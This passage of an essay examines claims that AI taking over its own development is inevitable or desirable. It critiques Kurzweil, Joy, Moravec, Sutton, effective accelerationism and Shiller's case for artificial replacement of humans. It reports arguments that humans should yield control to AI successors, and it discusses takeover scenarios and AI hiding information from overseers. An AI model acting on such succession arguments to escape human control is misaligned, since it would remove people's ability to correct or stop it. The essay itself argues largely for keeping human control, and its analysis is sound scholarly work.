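Kurzweil had evidence for the first premise from his own speech-recognition company. Each slightly better version raised sales. The previous version would sell for perhaps a quarter of the current price, and the company could not give away the one before that. Some competitors that fell behind went out of business. But those customers were paying for software that did what they wanted, and had no reason to pay for software that chose its own aims. The premise therefore supports automated execution better than automated direction. Both could still develop together, since customers will also pay to spend less time supervising.

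Kurzweil (2024) has since drawn a different lesson from the market. In *The Promise and Peril of AI*, he argues hopefully that each step towards superintelligence is "subject to market acceptance", which gives developers a reason to make it beneficial. However, if buyers can reject a step, then that step is not inevitable.

The second premise is true of anyone who refuses alone. If all competitors accept the same limit, none loses ground to the others, though all may give up some benefits. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that people would have to "repeal capitalism" to stop the progression towards intelligent machines. Yet governments have phased out profitable products without repealing capitalism, including leaded petrol and the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, although the existence of substitutes helped.

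To support the third premise, Kurzweil quoted Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who argued that modern medicine needs progress in chemistry, physics, computing and much else. Kurzweil rejected Kaczynski's conclusion that people should give up the whole system, but agreed that its benefits and risks are entangled. That entanglement is a good reason not to abolish chemistry, but it does little to show that people can't give up one particular use of it. A technology's dependence on others can even make restraint easier, as with advanced AI, which needs chips that very few companies know how to make.

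The fourth premise concerns underground work, which is usually slower than open work because secret projects have trouble hiring people and buying equipment. Training a leading AI model requires large data centres, which are hard to hide, but copying a finished model needs only storage. The premise is therefore much stronger for AI that already exists than for AI that nobody has built.

### The exchange with Bill Joy

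Kurzweil developed this case in answer to Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, whom he had helped alert to the dangers. Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in Wired in April 2000, dealt with genetics, nanotechnology (engineering matter at the scale of atoms) and robotics. Joy feared these fields because their products might copy themselves. Governments had developed nuclear weapons in their own laboratories from materials that are hard to obtain, whereas companies were developing the new technologies for profit, and knowledge alone might be enough to misuse them.

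Joy expected computers to reach human-level power in about thirty years. He worried that his own software tools might help people build "the technology that may replace our species". He rejected colonising space as a way out because it would leave most people behind. He also rejected defensive shields because he thought they would be about as dangerous as the threats, since a nanotechnological immune system for the planet might attack the living things it was supposed to protect.

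That left what Joy called relinquishment, limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He acknowledged that this would take inspections on an unprecedented scale, online as well as in laboratories, and that people would lose some privacy and companies some trade secrets. Scientists would need a code like the Hippocratic oath and the courage to report violations. But he did not believe it was too late to change course, and said he would have to stop his own work if he came to think that work made the world more dangerous.

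In *Promise + Peril*, published in October, Kurzweil (2000) accepted most of Joy's warning and wrote that he often ended up defending Joy against critics who thought such technologies impossible or far off. But he objected to giving up whole fields, which would mean telling people with cancer that research on their treatments had stopped because somebody might one day misuse it. He thought he and Joy differed over the "granularity" of relinquishment. Kaczynski wanted to renounce all technology and Joy certain fields, whereas Kurzweil would renounce only particular designs.

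Kurzweil called this "fine-grained" relinquishment and gave two examples. The first was a proposal by the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, that engineers agree not to build physical devices that can reproduce in a natural environment. The second was a ban on self-replicating devices that carry their own instructions for replication. In the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle's "Broadcast Architecture", each device would have to get those instructions from a secure central server, which could withhold them.

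Kurzweil also wanted regulators, police surveillance and technical defences. He was reassured by the record of computer viruses, whose damage he estimated at less than a tenth of one percent of the benefit of computers and networks. He admitted that viruses seldom kill anyone, but argued that people would respond far more seriously to a lethal threat. That is probably true, but antivirus companies improved their products by studying successful attacks, and the first successful attack with an engineered plague could be a catastrophe.

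The philosopher Max More was less conciliatory. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, he called relinquishment a "utopian fantasy" and pointed out that the world had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are comparatively easy to detect. Kurzweil later sounded closer to More. In remarks reprinted in the Kurzweil Library's *Promise and Peril of the 21st Century* (2003), he said that Joy's three technologies "cannot be stopped" and that pursuing broad relinquishment would only distract people from building defences.

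Two years later the opponents protested together in a New York Times article, *A recipe for destruction* (Kurzweil and Joy, 2005). American scientists had reconstructed the influenza virus that killed some 50 million people in 1918, and the government had put its full genome online. A passage quoted in Foresight Institute's *Kurzweil, Joy protest risky natural nanomachine recipe publication* called for international agreements to limit such publications and a "new Manhattan Project" to develop defences against viruses. Kurzweil was now asking scientists to hold back knowledge, though he wanted to limit its publication, while Joy had earlier wanted to limit the search for it.

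### Whether the concession fits with inevitability

Kurzweil can hold both views if the general advance of technology is inevitable and particular designs are not. But machines that direct their own development may be a particular design, and so may not be inevitable. Merkle's devices can replicate, but only with permission from outside. Developers could similarly let machines carry out development without letting them direct it, and technology would then never take the full control that Kurzweil predicted.

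If he replied that a fine-grained ban on AI would fail for the same reasons as a broad one, he would have to explain why the ban on self-replicating devices would hold, since somebody could profit from breaking that too. The best explanation is that a narrow ban leaves most of the benefits available. People who obey it give up roughly the difference in value between the best forbidden design and the best permitted one. If a device that consults a server is nearly as useful as one that does not, few people will risk building the forbidden kind.

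For AI that difference is small in 2026, because AI is still poor at choosing its own goals, but it may grow. Amdahl's law implies that human decisions will hold research back more as everything else gets faster, so the companies with the most capable AI would gain most from removing people from those decisions. Kurzweil's concession is therefore compatible with people being strongly tempted in the future to let AI choose its own goals, but not with the claim that nobody could resist.

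### Cases of restraint

In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, and researchers complied. In February 1975 about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. The American government soon required the scientists it funded to follow such rules, then relaxed them as the feared accidents did not happen. Kurzweil counts these guidelines as a success. They support his preference for narrow limits, and the pause shows that competing scientists can stop for a while when they trust one another to do the same. But the pause lasted only months, and nobody had to give up a valuable technology permanently.

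Heritable genome editing, which changes the DNA of embryos in ways that can pass to their descendants, is a harder test. More than seventy countries prohibit using it to start a pregnancy. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genomes he had edited as embryos. He had kept the work largely secret, as Kurzweil's fourth premise would predict. But other scientists condemned him instead of racing to catch up, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. Meanwhile, doctors began using the same tool, CRISPR, to treat sickle-cell disease with edits that patients do not pass on to their children. People had separated a forbidden use of a technology from a permitted one, which would be impossible if the third premise were true. The restraint may not last, since by 2025 American start-ups were raising money to develop embryo editing.

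Biological weapons were Joy's main example of successful relinquishment. The United States gave them up unilaterally in 1969, and most countries later joined a 1972 treaty banning them. Joy wrote in Wired that the United States reasoned it would be safer not to pursue such weapons because they take great effort to develop but are easy for others to copy. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least sixty people. Kurzweil was right that prohibited work can continue in secret. However, the United States kept to its decision for decades although its main rival was cheating, which is difficult to explain if competition always forces countries to develop a technology. It could do so because it had nuclear weapons and its generals saw little use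 for biological ones.

More was right that nuclear weapons had spread, but they have reached fewer countries than President Kennedy feared. In 1963 he thought fifteen to twenty-five countries might have them by the 1970s, and even now only nine do. Kurzweil recalled in 2024 that when he was a child, most people around him assumed nuclear war was "almost inevitable". He credits human wisdom with avoiding it and takes this as a sign that people can handle AI responsibly too.

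His example shows that nearly everyone can be wrong in thinking an outcome is inevitable. It is weaker evidence about AI, for two reasons. Governments refrained from using nuclear weapons but still built tens of thousands of them, and luck may have helped as much as wisdom in preventing their use. Also, a country that started a nuclear war could expect to be destroyed in return, whereas companies expect large profits from being the first to automate their research.

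In these cases, restraint lasted longest where it required little sacrifice. It also helped if outsiders could recognise a violation. Joy observed that verification gets harder the more a forbidden activity resembles a legitimate one. Limits on automated direction would be hard to verify for this reason, because a machine that sets research goals may use the same model and data centre as one that carries out people's goals. Inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can find out whether a person or a machine chose an experiment.

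### How a prediction can fulfil itself

In their history of such forecasts, Fisher and Severini argue that believing in inevitability can help to bring it about. If human-level AI does become inevitable, they write, a large part of the reason will be that enough powerful competitors believed it was. They distinguish "strong" believers, such as Kurzweil, who think AI is certain to transform society, from "weak" ones, who think it likely. Altman took the strong view in 2021 when he wrote of "unstoppable" changes.

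For example, two companies might each be deciding whether to build a dangerous system. The table gives the value of each outcome to one company, and the other company's values are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Company holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Company builds | 2 | 1 |

Suppose the company thinks its rival will hold back with probability q. Holding back is then worth 3q on average, and building is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q, so holding back is better if q is more than one half. Two companies that trust each other will both hold back, but they will both build if a forecaster convinces them that the race is inevitable.

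Now suppose that building while the rival holds back is worth 4 instead of 2. Building is then worth 1 + 3q, which is always more than the 3q from holding back. The company will build no matter what it expects its rival to do, so the forecast describes the race but doesn't cause it. To stop the race, someone would have to change the rewards, for instance by fining companies that build.

We therefore need evidence of how companies would behave if they were sure that their rivals would stop. Altman's call for limits on recursive self-improvement suggests that he would prefer mutual restraint, but he risks little by making it. Better evidence would be internal documents in which executives approve spending because they think a rival will build the system anyway, or a company that slows down after inspectors confirm that its rivals have. Researchers could also compare companies with similar finances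 whose leaders disagree about the forecast, and see whether the believers invest more. The rapid growth in spending on AI chips does not show that belief in the forecast drives investment, because the companies were also finding more customers for AI. Fisher and Severini give a plausible mechanism but do not test it in any of these ways.

The first atomic bomb provides a partial test. American scientists began the project largely because they feared that Hitler would get a bomb. After Germany surrendered in May 1945, some of them thought the work should stop, but Robert Oppenheimer, who led it, argued for going on. Joy attributes the decision to continue mostly to momentum, since the first test explosion was so close. The physicist Joseph Rotblat had left some months earlier, once he learned that Germany was not building a bomb, but he was the only one who left for that reason. The project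 therefore continued after the fear that helped start it was gone, though the United States was still fighting Japan, which is why the test is only partial.

Forecasts can also reinforce one another. Fisher and Severini note that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* relied on surveys of experts instead of Kurzweil's curves. But only 31% of the experts asked replied to the more recent survey, and most respondents came from conferences run by the survey's organisers. People who already took human-level AI seriously were probably more likely to answer. If so, singularity forecasts influenced the expert opinion that later seemed to confirm them.

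Belief in inevitability can also affect the public. Hartman, Ong and colleagues (2025) warn in *We Need Responsible, Application-Driven (RAD) AI Research* that researchers who accept technological determinism treat communities as future adopters who have no say in the design. Developers who never ask people whether they want a system will not find out when they don't. Decades earlier, the economist Seymour Melman had a similar worry about theories of runaway weapons. In a passage that Winner quotes, he said that people may be captives, "but only of other men", and that blaming the machine makes it harder to act against those in charge.

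### Likely without being inevitable

Competition can make a takeover very likely even if every step towards it is a free choice, so Kurzweil can expect one without relying on a law of history or a self-fulfilling prophecy. Suppose that ten companies could let AI direct its own development, and that each is 90% likely to hold back in any given year. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35%, for one year and about 4% for three years. At least one company will therefore almost certainly go ahead within three years without being forced to, and the others will then be under more pressure to follow.

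Military competition makes this worse, because a government could have good reasons to compete even if it regrets the competition. Kurzweil asks whether people would want their own side to respect a ban on autonomous weapons if an enemy did not. He notes that every major military power except China has declined to support the campaign for a ban, and that China later said it opposed only the use of such weapons, not their development.

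This is a good argument for expecting the takeover, and the cases of restraint do not refute it, because in most of them the temptation was weaker. But the calculation assumes that the companies decide independently. A law that binds all ten and that inspectors can enforce replaces ten decisions with one. Governments would then have to reach a similar agreement with one another, which is hard, though fewer parties would need to agree. It also gets harder with time, because cheaper computing lets more companies build advanced AI. With twenty companies instead of ten, the chance that all hold back for a year falls from 35% to 12%.

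Kurzweil's more recent statements fit this weaker claim better than the one he made in 2003. In 2024 he wrote that it is "very difficult" to restrict any fundamental AI capability usefully, which is weaker than saying it cannot be done. He also found it encouraging that governments had begun to regulate AI.

Heilbroner thought technological determinism was a problem of a particular period, when market forces and science had sped up technical change but the means of controlling it were still rudimentary. He expected the problem to last until the public had far more control over technology than it had in 1967. On his view, anyone asking whether machines will take over their own development should study the institutions that could prevent it as closely as they study the machines.

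## Arguments that the handover would be good

If people can still stop machines from taking over the development of technology, they have to decide whether to do so. Some writers hold, or come close to holding, the normative claim that technology should take over its own development. Most of them argue that intelligent machines would be worthy successors to humanity. Kurzweil argues instead that people will merge with AI, so control by AI will be a form of control by people.

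### A duty to build and a duty to let go

In his 2024 essay on the promise and peril of AI, Kurzweil writes that people have a "moral imperative" to realise the promise of new technologies while reducing the danger. He expects AI to help overcome disease, poverty and environmental damage. This duty to develop AI does not imply a duty to let AI direct its own development. A hospital could have a duty to buy the best surgical robot without having a duty to let the robot decide who needs surgery.

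The second duty is hard to find in Kurzweil's writing. In the same essay, he calls better human governance and social institutions the most important means of keeping AI safe. When Ira Flatow asked him in a Science Friday interview that month whether he expected AI to take over, Kurzweil answered, "Well, yes and no," and said that AI needs more guidelines and that companies have good reason to fear being sued. He predicts that technology will take full control of its own progress, and his enthusiasm makes the prediction sound like advice, but he does not argue that people ought to give up control.

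Someone could argue that the first duty implies the second because human decisions take time, and people die during the delay. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that letting AI direct research would end all these deaths one year sooner, but would also carry some chance of killing all 8.2 billion people alive. The expected deaths would exceed the lives saved if that chance were above about 0.7% (60 million divided by 8.2 billion). If the handover only cured cancer a year sooner, the limit would be about 0.12%. A gain of ten years would justify ten times the risk. The argument therefore depends on how much time a handover would save and how dangerous it would be. Kurzweil wrote in his 2024 book that if people fail to meet the challenges of these technologies, "our very survival is in question".

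### Moravec's mind children

Hans Moravec argued that people should welcome intelligent machines as their descendants. In *Mind Children* (1988), he expected machines to learn to handle their own "maintenance, reproduction, and self-improvement without help", after which human culture could continue without human beings. Ten years later, in *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, a summary of his book *Robot*, he argued that future machines will be "ourselves in more potent form", so people should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute".

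Moravec's argument assumes that the machines will be humanity's children, and that parents should want their children to flourish even if the children surpass them. The first premise is partly true, since today's language models learn from human writing and so inherit human culture. But an encyclopaedia also inherits culture, and that gives people no reason to make way for it. Parents owe something to their children because children have lives of their own that can go well or badly, and inheriting culture doesn't show that machines will have such lives. The analogy also doesn't support replacing humans, since children don't usually need their parents to disappear.

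Moravec's practical proposals were more cautious than his metaphor. In a 1994 talk, *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, he imagined robots that accept purposes from people, including "make a smarter robot", and automated researchers that improve one another. But only humans would vote, and human customers would decide which products succeeded. Engineers would build a version of corporate law into the machines' motives, so that they would not want to cheat. He thought "freely compounding superintelligence" was too dangerous for Earth and should grow in space. He therefore wanted machines on Earth to pursue goals set by people, and would have let machines choose their own goals only elsewhere in the solar system. Even there, he expected some of the resulting beings to be dangerous enough that Earth might need a planetary defence.

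### Sutton's case for succession

The computer scientist Richard Sutton argues for succession more directly. Sutton won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for work on reinforcement learning, in which machines learn from rewards. In 2025 he told Patel that succession to AI or to "augmented humans" is inevitable, for four reasons:

1. No government or organisation can set a single course for humanity.
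2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions.
3. They will not stop at human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

The first reason doesn't rule out restraint, because countries can agree on one limit without agreeing on how to run the world. The fourth isn't reliable even among people, whose wealth and power often depend on law and inheritance. Even if all four reasons were true, they would support only a forecast.

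Sutton also compares AI to children to argue that succession would be good. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, which reposts parts of a Wall Street Journal essay, quotes him asking whether parents would want a button that turns off a child who does the wrong thing. Parents would not want one, but children start out weak and spend years learning to live with others, and as adults they face laws that police and courts enforce. A society that gave its children great power at birth would probably want some way to stop them.

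Patel objected that kinship does not make a successor good. He pointed out that Nazis were human, and that people would worry about handing power to a future generation of Nazis. Sutton replied that humanity's record is poor, so he is open to change, and that people should not feel entitled to the future just because they were here first. Patel answered that discontent is no reason to accept just any change. He gave the example of Russians in the 1900s, who had good reason to want the tsar gone but also had reason to ask what would replace him.

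Sutton weakened the comparison himself when he told Patel that it is "our choice" whether to regard AIs as our offspring or to be horrified by them. If people can choose either attitude, kinship can't be a reason to accept succession. They would need some other reason to choose the attitude that favours it.

Sutton expects people and machines to live together, each pursuing its own goals to mutual benefit. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* describes this as "decentralized cooperation". Mutual benefit requires each side to have something the other wants. Horses were valuable partners until engines did their work more cheaply, and the number of horses and mules in the United States then fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960. Moravec describes the same point for humans as "when we can no longer contribute".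 At a 2023 conference in Toronto, Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas told Sutton that history contains virtually no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. But people have wiped out many less intelligent species, such as the dodo and the great auk, usually without intending to.

At the same conference, according to Rifat in *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton also said that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves, and that people might regard some of them as citizens, though not systems such as self-driving cars. This is a serious point if a machine is conscious and has interests of its own. Moravec would answer that engineers can build machines to enjoy serving, but many people would find that troubling. Still, citizenship would not give AI the right to direct its own development. Human citizens may not breed dangerous viruses at home, and a law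 could similarly forbid any citizen, human or artificial, to build a more powerful AI without permission.

Sutton is also trying to design machines that set some of their own goals. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) describes his plan for an agent that invents its own sub-problems, as a baby does when it tries to make a toy repeat a sound. The agent would choose what to work on, but always in pursuit of a reward, which in ordinary reinforcement learning comes from the designers. Sutton can't yet demonstrate the design at large scale because neural networks still tend to forget old skills as they learn new ones. According to NUS News, he thought in 2025 that superintelligent agents were several decades away, and that agents that design things without prompting were even further off.

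### Appeals to evolution and physics

Some supporters of succession think that it follows the course of history or nature. In the abstract of *The future of AI* (2026), Sutton suggests that the universe was bound to produce AI and that people should therefore embrace it. He told Patel that the universe has gone from dust to stars, then to planets with life, and now to designed things, and that in this last stage AIs will design other AIs. The Google co-founder Larry Page has reportedly called digital life the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. According to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), he dismissed efforts to protect human consciousness from AI as "speciesist".

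None of this shows that the next step is good. In 1740 the philosopher David Hume observed that writers often move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining how. Evolution produced human intelligence, but it also produced many parasites and left many cave fish without eyes. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, so a later species need not be better than an earlier one in any other way. An event can also be inevitable and still be terrible, as death often is.

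Sutton could reply that he values intelligence for its own sake, and that cosmic history only illustrates how it grows. But an intelligent being can be cruel, so he would still need to say what the successors would do with their intelligence. In the passages that Slashdot reposts, he says that human extinction would be acceptable if people really were "holding the universe back from being the best universe that it could". Judging whether they are requires a standard for the best universe, and someone to apply it. If people apply it, they are still making the most important decision about technology, and if the machines apply it, they have a stake in the result.

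Effective accelerationism, a movement that wants to speed up technological growth, appeals to physics as well as evolution. Its co-founder Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist whom *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism* identifies as the person behind the pen name Beff Jezos, set out the theory with a writer called bayeslord. Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, argue roughly as follows:

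1. The universe favours arrangements of matter that capture more free energy, meaning energy that can do work, and turn it into entropy, or disorder.
2. Life, intelligence and capitalism are such arrangements, and greater intelligence captures more energy.
3. People should follow this "will of the universe" and speed the process up, without any particular loyalty to biological life.

The physics does not support the first premise in this general form. Jezos and bayeslord cite a result known as the fluctuation theorem. For matter in contact with surroundings at temperature T, it implies that

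probability of a process / probability of the same process in reverse = e^(Q/kT)

Q is the heat that the process releases, and k is a constant of nature. If Q is large, the process almost never runs backwards, which is why ash does not turn back into wood. But the equation compares a process only with its own reverse. It can't be used to predict whether a forest will burn or keep growing, let alone whether the universe favours machines over people. The physicist Jeremy England has used such results to argue that matter with a steady supply of energy can organise itself to absorb more of it. However, this depends on the conditions and is not a law about where civilisations are heading.

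The third premise would not follow even if the physics were right. A reader of *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* imagines a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because it is the will of the universe for her body to feed younger living things. The doctor's facts about nutrients may be correct, but they are no reason to let her die. The equation also has no term for utility, which is a value, so the premise would still not follow if Jezos and bayeslord answered that they want energy converted into "utility" and not merely into entropy.

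Jezos and bayeslord also argue that people can't predict a complex society well enough to control it from the top, so it is better to let many approaches compete. This is a reasonable argument for experiments and against a single plan for the world. But if variety helps a society adapt, a general handover to AI may be a poor idea, because machines from a few companies would make decisions that billions of people now make separately.

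### Shiller's argument for replacement

The philosopher Derek Shiller made a more careful case in the journal *Bioethics* in 2017. In *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, he argues that people should arrange their own extinction if they can create artificial beings with much better lives. He doesn't rely on evolution or inevitability. His argument has four main premises:

1. People will be able to create artificial minds that match natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness and the capacity for happiness.
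2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out human defects such as ageing, cruelty and prejudice.
3. If people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at comparatively little cost to themselves, they should, even if this changes who will exist.
4. Resources are limited, and artificial beings could use them to live better lives than humans can.

Shiller supports the third premise by comparing it with most people's view that it is wrong to warm the climate for a small gain today, even though the people who suffer from the warming would never have been born under a different policy. Shiller sees no clear difference between a reason not to make the future worse and a reason to make it better.

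The second and fourth premises are weaker. Chan and colleagues report that recent generations of AI have become harder to oversee, which is reason to doubt that good character will be easy to build in. Limited resources also do not require human extinction. If ten million people used a thousandth of the resources that artificial beings could use, keeping them would reduce the benefit by about a thousandth. Shiller accepts that a small number of humans might remain for the sake of diversity, so his argument supports a much smaller human population better than it supports extinction.

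The philosopher Richard Kraut holds that people have a duty to keep humans in existence for as long as the universe allows. He bases this on beneficence, the duty to do good, and on the good things in human lives. *What Justifies a Future with Humans in It?*, also published in *Bioethics*, replies that beneficence could instead permit human extinction if descendants unlike present humans could enjoy greater goods. This supports Shiller only if such descendants would be better off.

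If Shiller's argument succeeds, it is a reason not to let AI direct its own development too early. He assumes throughout that people choose what the new beings are like. For example, he answers the objection that imperfection gives life depth by saying that designers could give artificial beings whatever imperfections are good for them. If machines design their successors, nobody can promise that those successors will be happy or kind. People who accept his conclusion should therefore want to keep control of AI design at least until they know how to produce the beings he describes.

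### Whether the successors would be conscious

If the successors had no experiences, nobody would enjoy the better lives that are supposed to justify replacement. Shiller calls it "very reasonable" to doubt that people could ever know whether artificial minds are conscious. He briefly argues that such minds could be conscious, because engineers may one day copy the function of every neuron, and a being made of such copies would behave as we do for the same reasons. That would be fairly strong evidence that copies of brains are conscious, but it is much weaker evidence for language models, which learned to imitate human writing and don't reproduce the structure of a brain.

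Jezos and bayeslord reply that evolution would favor conscious intelligences over unconscious "zombie" ones, but they do not show that consciousness gives machines an advantage. Chess programs beat every human player, and few people think this is because the programs are conscious. Even if conscious machines would eventually win, unconscious ones might replace humanity first, because they would only have to outcompete people.

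The case for replacement depends on how likely the machines are to be conscious. Suppose an artificial future would be three times as good as a human one if the machines were conscious, and worth nothing otherwise. Replacement would then have the higher expected value only if the chance of consciousness were above one third. But people could also wait for better evidence and replace themselves later, whereas they could not reverse their own extinction. When an irreversible choice can be delayed with little loss, it is usually better to wait, even if the odds look fairly good.

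### Consent

Shiller rejects forced replacement and asks nobody to commit suicide. In his view, humanity could end over generations as people chose to have artificial children, or fewer children, and he does not want to bar anyone from having natural ones. But humanity would probably not end this way unless nearly everyone agreed in every generation. Suppose 95% of people stopped having children, while the other 5%, about 410 million, had three surviving children per couple. If those children wanted families of the same size, the population would grow by half in each generation and reach 8.2 billion again in about two centuries.

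Philosophers also disagree about whether a painless, voluntary extinction would be bad. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes three positions. On equivalence views, extinction is bad only if the way it happens is bad, for instance if it kills people who want to live. Further-loss views also count the loss of everything valuable the future would have contained. Pro-extinctionist views hold that a world without humans would be better. Believers in worthy successors can reply to further-loss views that the machines will carry that value forward, but this does not answer living people who object.

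Sutton agrees that consent matters, and told Patel that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". He also argued that people would have little control to lose, since most already have no influence over governments or nuclear weapons. An interview with him in a series about "worthy successors" is titled *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*. But citizens have removed many bad governments, and they might not be able to remove a superintelligent one. Sutton's wish for voluntary change also conflicts with his claim that succession is inevitable and with his dislike of central control, because people can refuse a change only if something protects them when they do.

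### Kurzweil's merger

Kurzweil's 2024 essay offers a different reason for accepting control by AI. It can be set out in four steps:

1. "Human control" is a hazy notion. If people order an AI to stop a nuclear attack, it is unclear how much freedom the AI should have in deciding how.
2. People will be unable to understand most decisions of a superintelligent AI fully, even if it explains them. The best human Go player could not entirely follow the reasoning of a far stronger program.
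3. Each step towards superintelligence has to win acceptance in the market, so AI will reflect human values. In an important sense, it "will *be* us".
4. People will add nonbiological parts to their brains from the 2030s, and by the late 2030s their thinking will be largely nonbiological.

Kurzweil concludes that people should concentrate on making AI safe and beneficial rather than rely on an "unstable distinction" between humans and AI. In 2001, he had already predicted that civilisation would "remain human" after most of its intelligence was no longer biological.

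The first step gives his conclusion little support. Noon is different from midnight even though there is no exact moment when day becomes night. A government can likewise let a defence system shoot down missiles and forbid it to attack cities, which leaves some cases unclear but settles many others.

The second step is already true of many experts. Patients rarely understand everything a surgeon does, but they can decide whether to have the operation and can see whether they recover. Companies could also set goals for AI and judge its results without following all its reasoning. This becomes dangerous if companies can't judge the results either, or if the AI hides relevant information. Kurzweil recognises the danger of hidden information and points to research on getting AI systems to report what they know instead of what people want to hear.

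The market in the third step responds to buyers, who are not always the people a product affects. Factories, for example, sold goods that customers wanted while polluting everyone's air. The main customers for automated AI research are AI companies, which want better models sooner, and their approval is weak evidence that other people accept the result. Kurzweil wants the powers of AI distributed widely so that they reflect the values of humanity as a whole, but competition doesn't guarantee this.

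The fourth step is about how much thinking each part of a mind does, but a part can do most of the thinking without being in charge. A calculator, for example, can do nearly all of an accountant's arithmetic without deciding anything about the accounts.

### A person with an implanted AI

Suppose a company builds an AI, implants it in a woman's brain and can update it remotely. The AI makes some of her hundred daily decisions for her. The table is based on the assumption that these are scattered at random among the ones she makes herself.

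| Share the AI makes | Decisions left to her each day | Chance that ten decisions in a row are all hers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 90% |
| 50% | 50 | 0.1% |
| 99% | 1 | practically zero |

Whether she is still in charge at 1% depends on which decision the AI makes. If it chooses her route to work, she has lost very little control. If its one daily decision is whether to accept the company's next update, the company may soon control much more.

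When the AI makes 50% of a person's choices, almost every ten-step plan includes some of the AI's choices. Her own choices also respond to situations that the AI helped create. If the company offers to raise the share to 60%, the AI is as likely as she is to decide whether to accept. Each increase therefore makes her consent to the next one less meaningful.

If an AI made 99% of her decisions, she could still be in charge if the remaining 1% set the AI's goals and she could reject its choices. A prime minister is likewise in charge of a government while personally making only a tiny fraction of its decisions. But if the company sets the goals and she can't tell the AI's suggestions from her own thoughts, the company controls most of what she does. With ten million customers, it could change the decisions of all of them in one update.

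Kurzweil might reply that unconscious processes in the brain already make most of our decisions, and we still call those decisions ours. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks only biological tissue can belong to a person, since an implant could be as much a part of someone as their memory is. But no company can rewrite the unconscious processes of millions of people overnight, as it might be able to do with implants. The important questions are who can change the system and whether the user can inspect and refuse the changes, and they would be just as important if the implant were made of living neurons.

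Kurzweil predicts in his 2024 book that the nonbiological parts of our minds will provide thousands of times as much cognitive capacity as the biological parts. At two thousand times, the biological share would be 0.05%. He told Science Friday that he would like thoughts to "just" appear in the brain, without the delay of typing on a phone. One advantage of having to look something up is that people know where the answer came from.

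Moravec, who also expected people to turn themselves into machines, did not think this would make them safe for others. In his 1994 talk, he proposed that anyone who wanted to exceed broad human limits should give up their legal status as a human being and leave Earth. Kurzweil conceded in 2001 that the chance to merge would not necessarily reassure people who want to remain unenhanced. So even a successful merger would protect only the people who merged and controlled their own implants.

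### Which comes first

The merger can protect people from AI that directs its own development only if it happens first, and on Kurzweil's timetable it happens later. He expects human-level AI in 2029, direct links between the cloud and the upper layers of the brain in the 2030s, and largely nonbiological thinking late in that decade. For about eight years, then, AI could do AI research as well as people while human thinking remained mostly biological. METR estimates that Anthropic is already improving its models about twice as fast as before. If the pace rose no further, those eight years would bring about sixteen years of progress at the earlier rate.

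Brain interfaces are much further from what Kurzweil describes than AI is from automating its own research. Neuralink, which Elon Musk co-founded, first implanted its device in a person in January 2024 and had reached twelve people by September 2025. The device has 1,024 electrodes, whereas a brain has about 86 billion neurons. It lets people with paralysis move a cursor by intending to move. In 2023 researchers at Stanford reported that another implant let a woman who had lost clear speech communicate at 62 words a minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. That implant mainly sent information from the brain to the computer. Others can send simple signals into the nervous system, such as sounds or a sense of touch, but no implant can supply a thought or add layers to the brain.

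Progress in recording from the brain has also been slow. In 2011 the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. At that rate, it would take about seventy years to go from a thousand neurons to a million. Kurzweil is counting on nanotechnology rather than electrodes to link the brain to computers, and a new method could be much faster. But nobody has such a device. Any brain implant also needs surgery or something like it, followed by years of safety trials, while an AI company can install a new model in its research department in a day.

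Kurzweil expects self-improving AI and nanotechnology to merge people with machines in the 2030s, and advanced AI might help to design the interfaces. This would shorten the gap, but powerful AI would then have to come before the merger. People would have to control that AI by ordinary means until the interfaces were ready, so Kurzweil needs the hazy notion of human control for this period.

He could avoid the problem by saying that the merger has already begun. "We are already a human-machine civilization," he writes, and he often points out that hardly anyone leaves home without a phone. In this loose sense, Anthropic's engineers have merged with Claude, but they can still disagree with it, switch it off or use another model. If these abilities are part of what makes the merger harmless, people should keep them as the connection becomes closer. If only a closer merger would protect people,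 they have a reason to delay automated direction until it exists.

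## What designers answer for when AI designs AI

Ordinary human engineers are building the systems that may one day direct their own development. One of the best-known methods for taking responsibility for this work is value sensitive design, in which designers build human values into a technology throughout its design. The American researcher Batya Friedman and her colleagues began developing it in the 1990s.

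### How value sensitive design works

Dignum (2017) writes in *Responsible Autonomy* that the method rests on the premise that "design is never value free". Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, give the example of Baron Haussmann's rebuilding of Paris. His wide boulevards let troops move quickly and made protest harder, and Parisians lived with that choice whether or not they agreed with it.

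Designers who use the method move back and forth between three kinds of investigation. Friedman and her colleagues applied it to cookies, the small files that websites store on people's computers, often without their knowledge.

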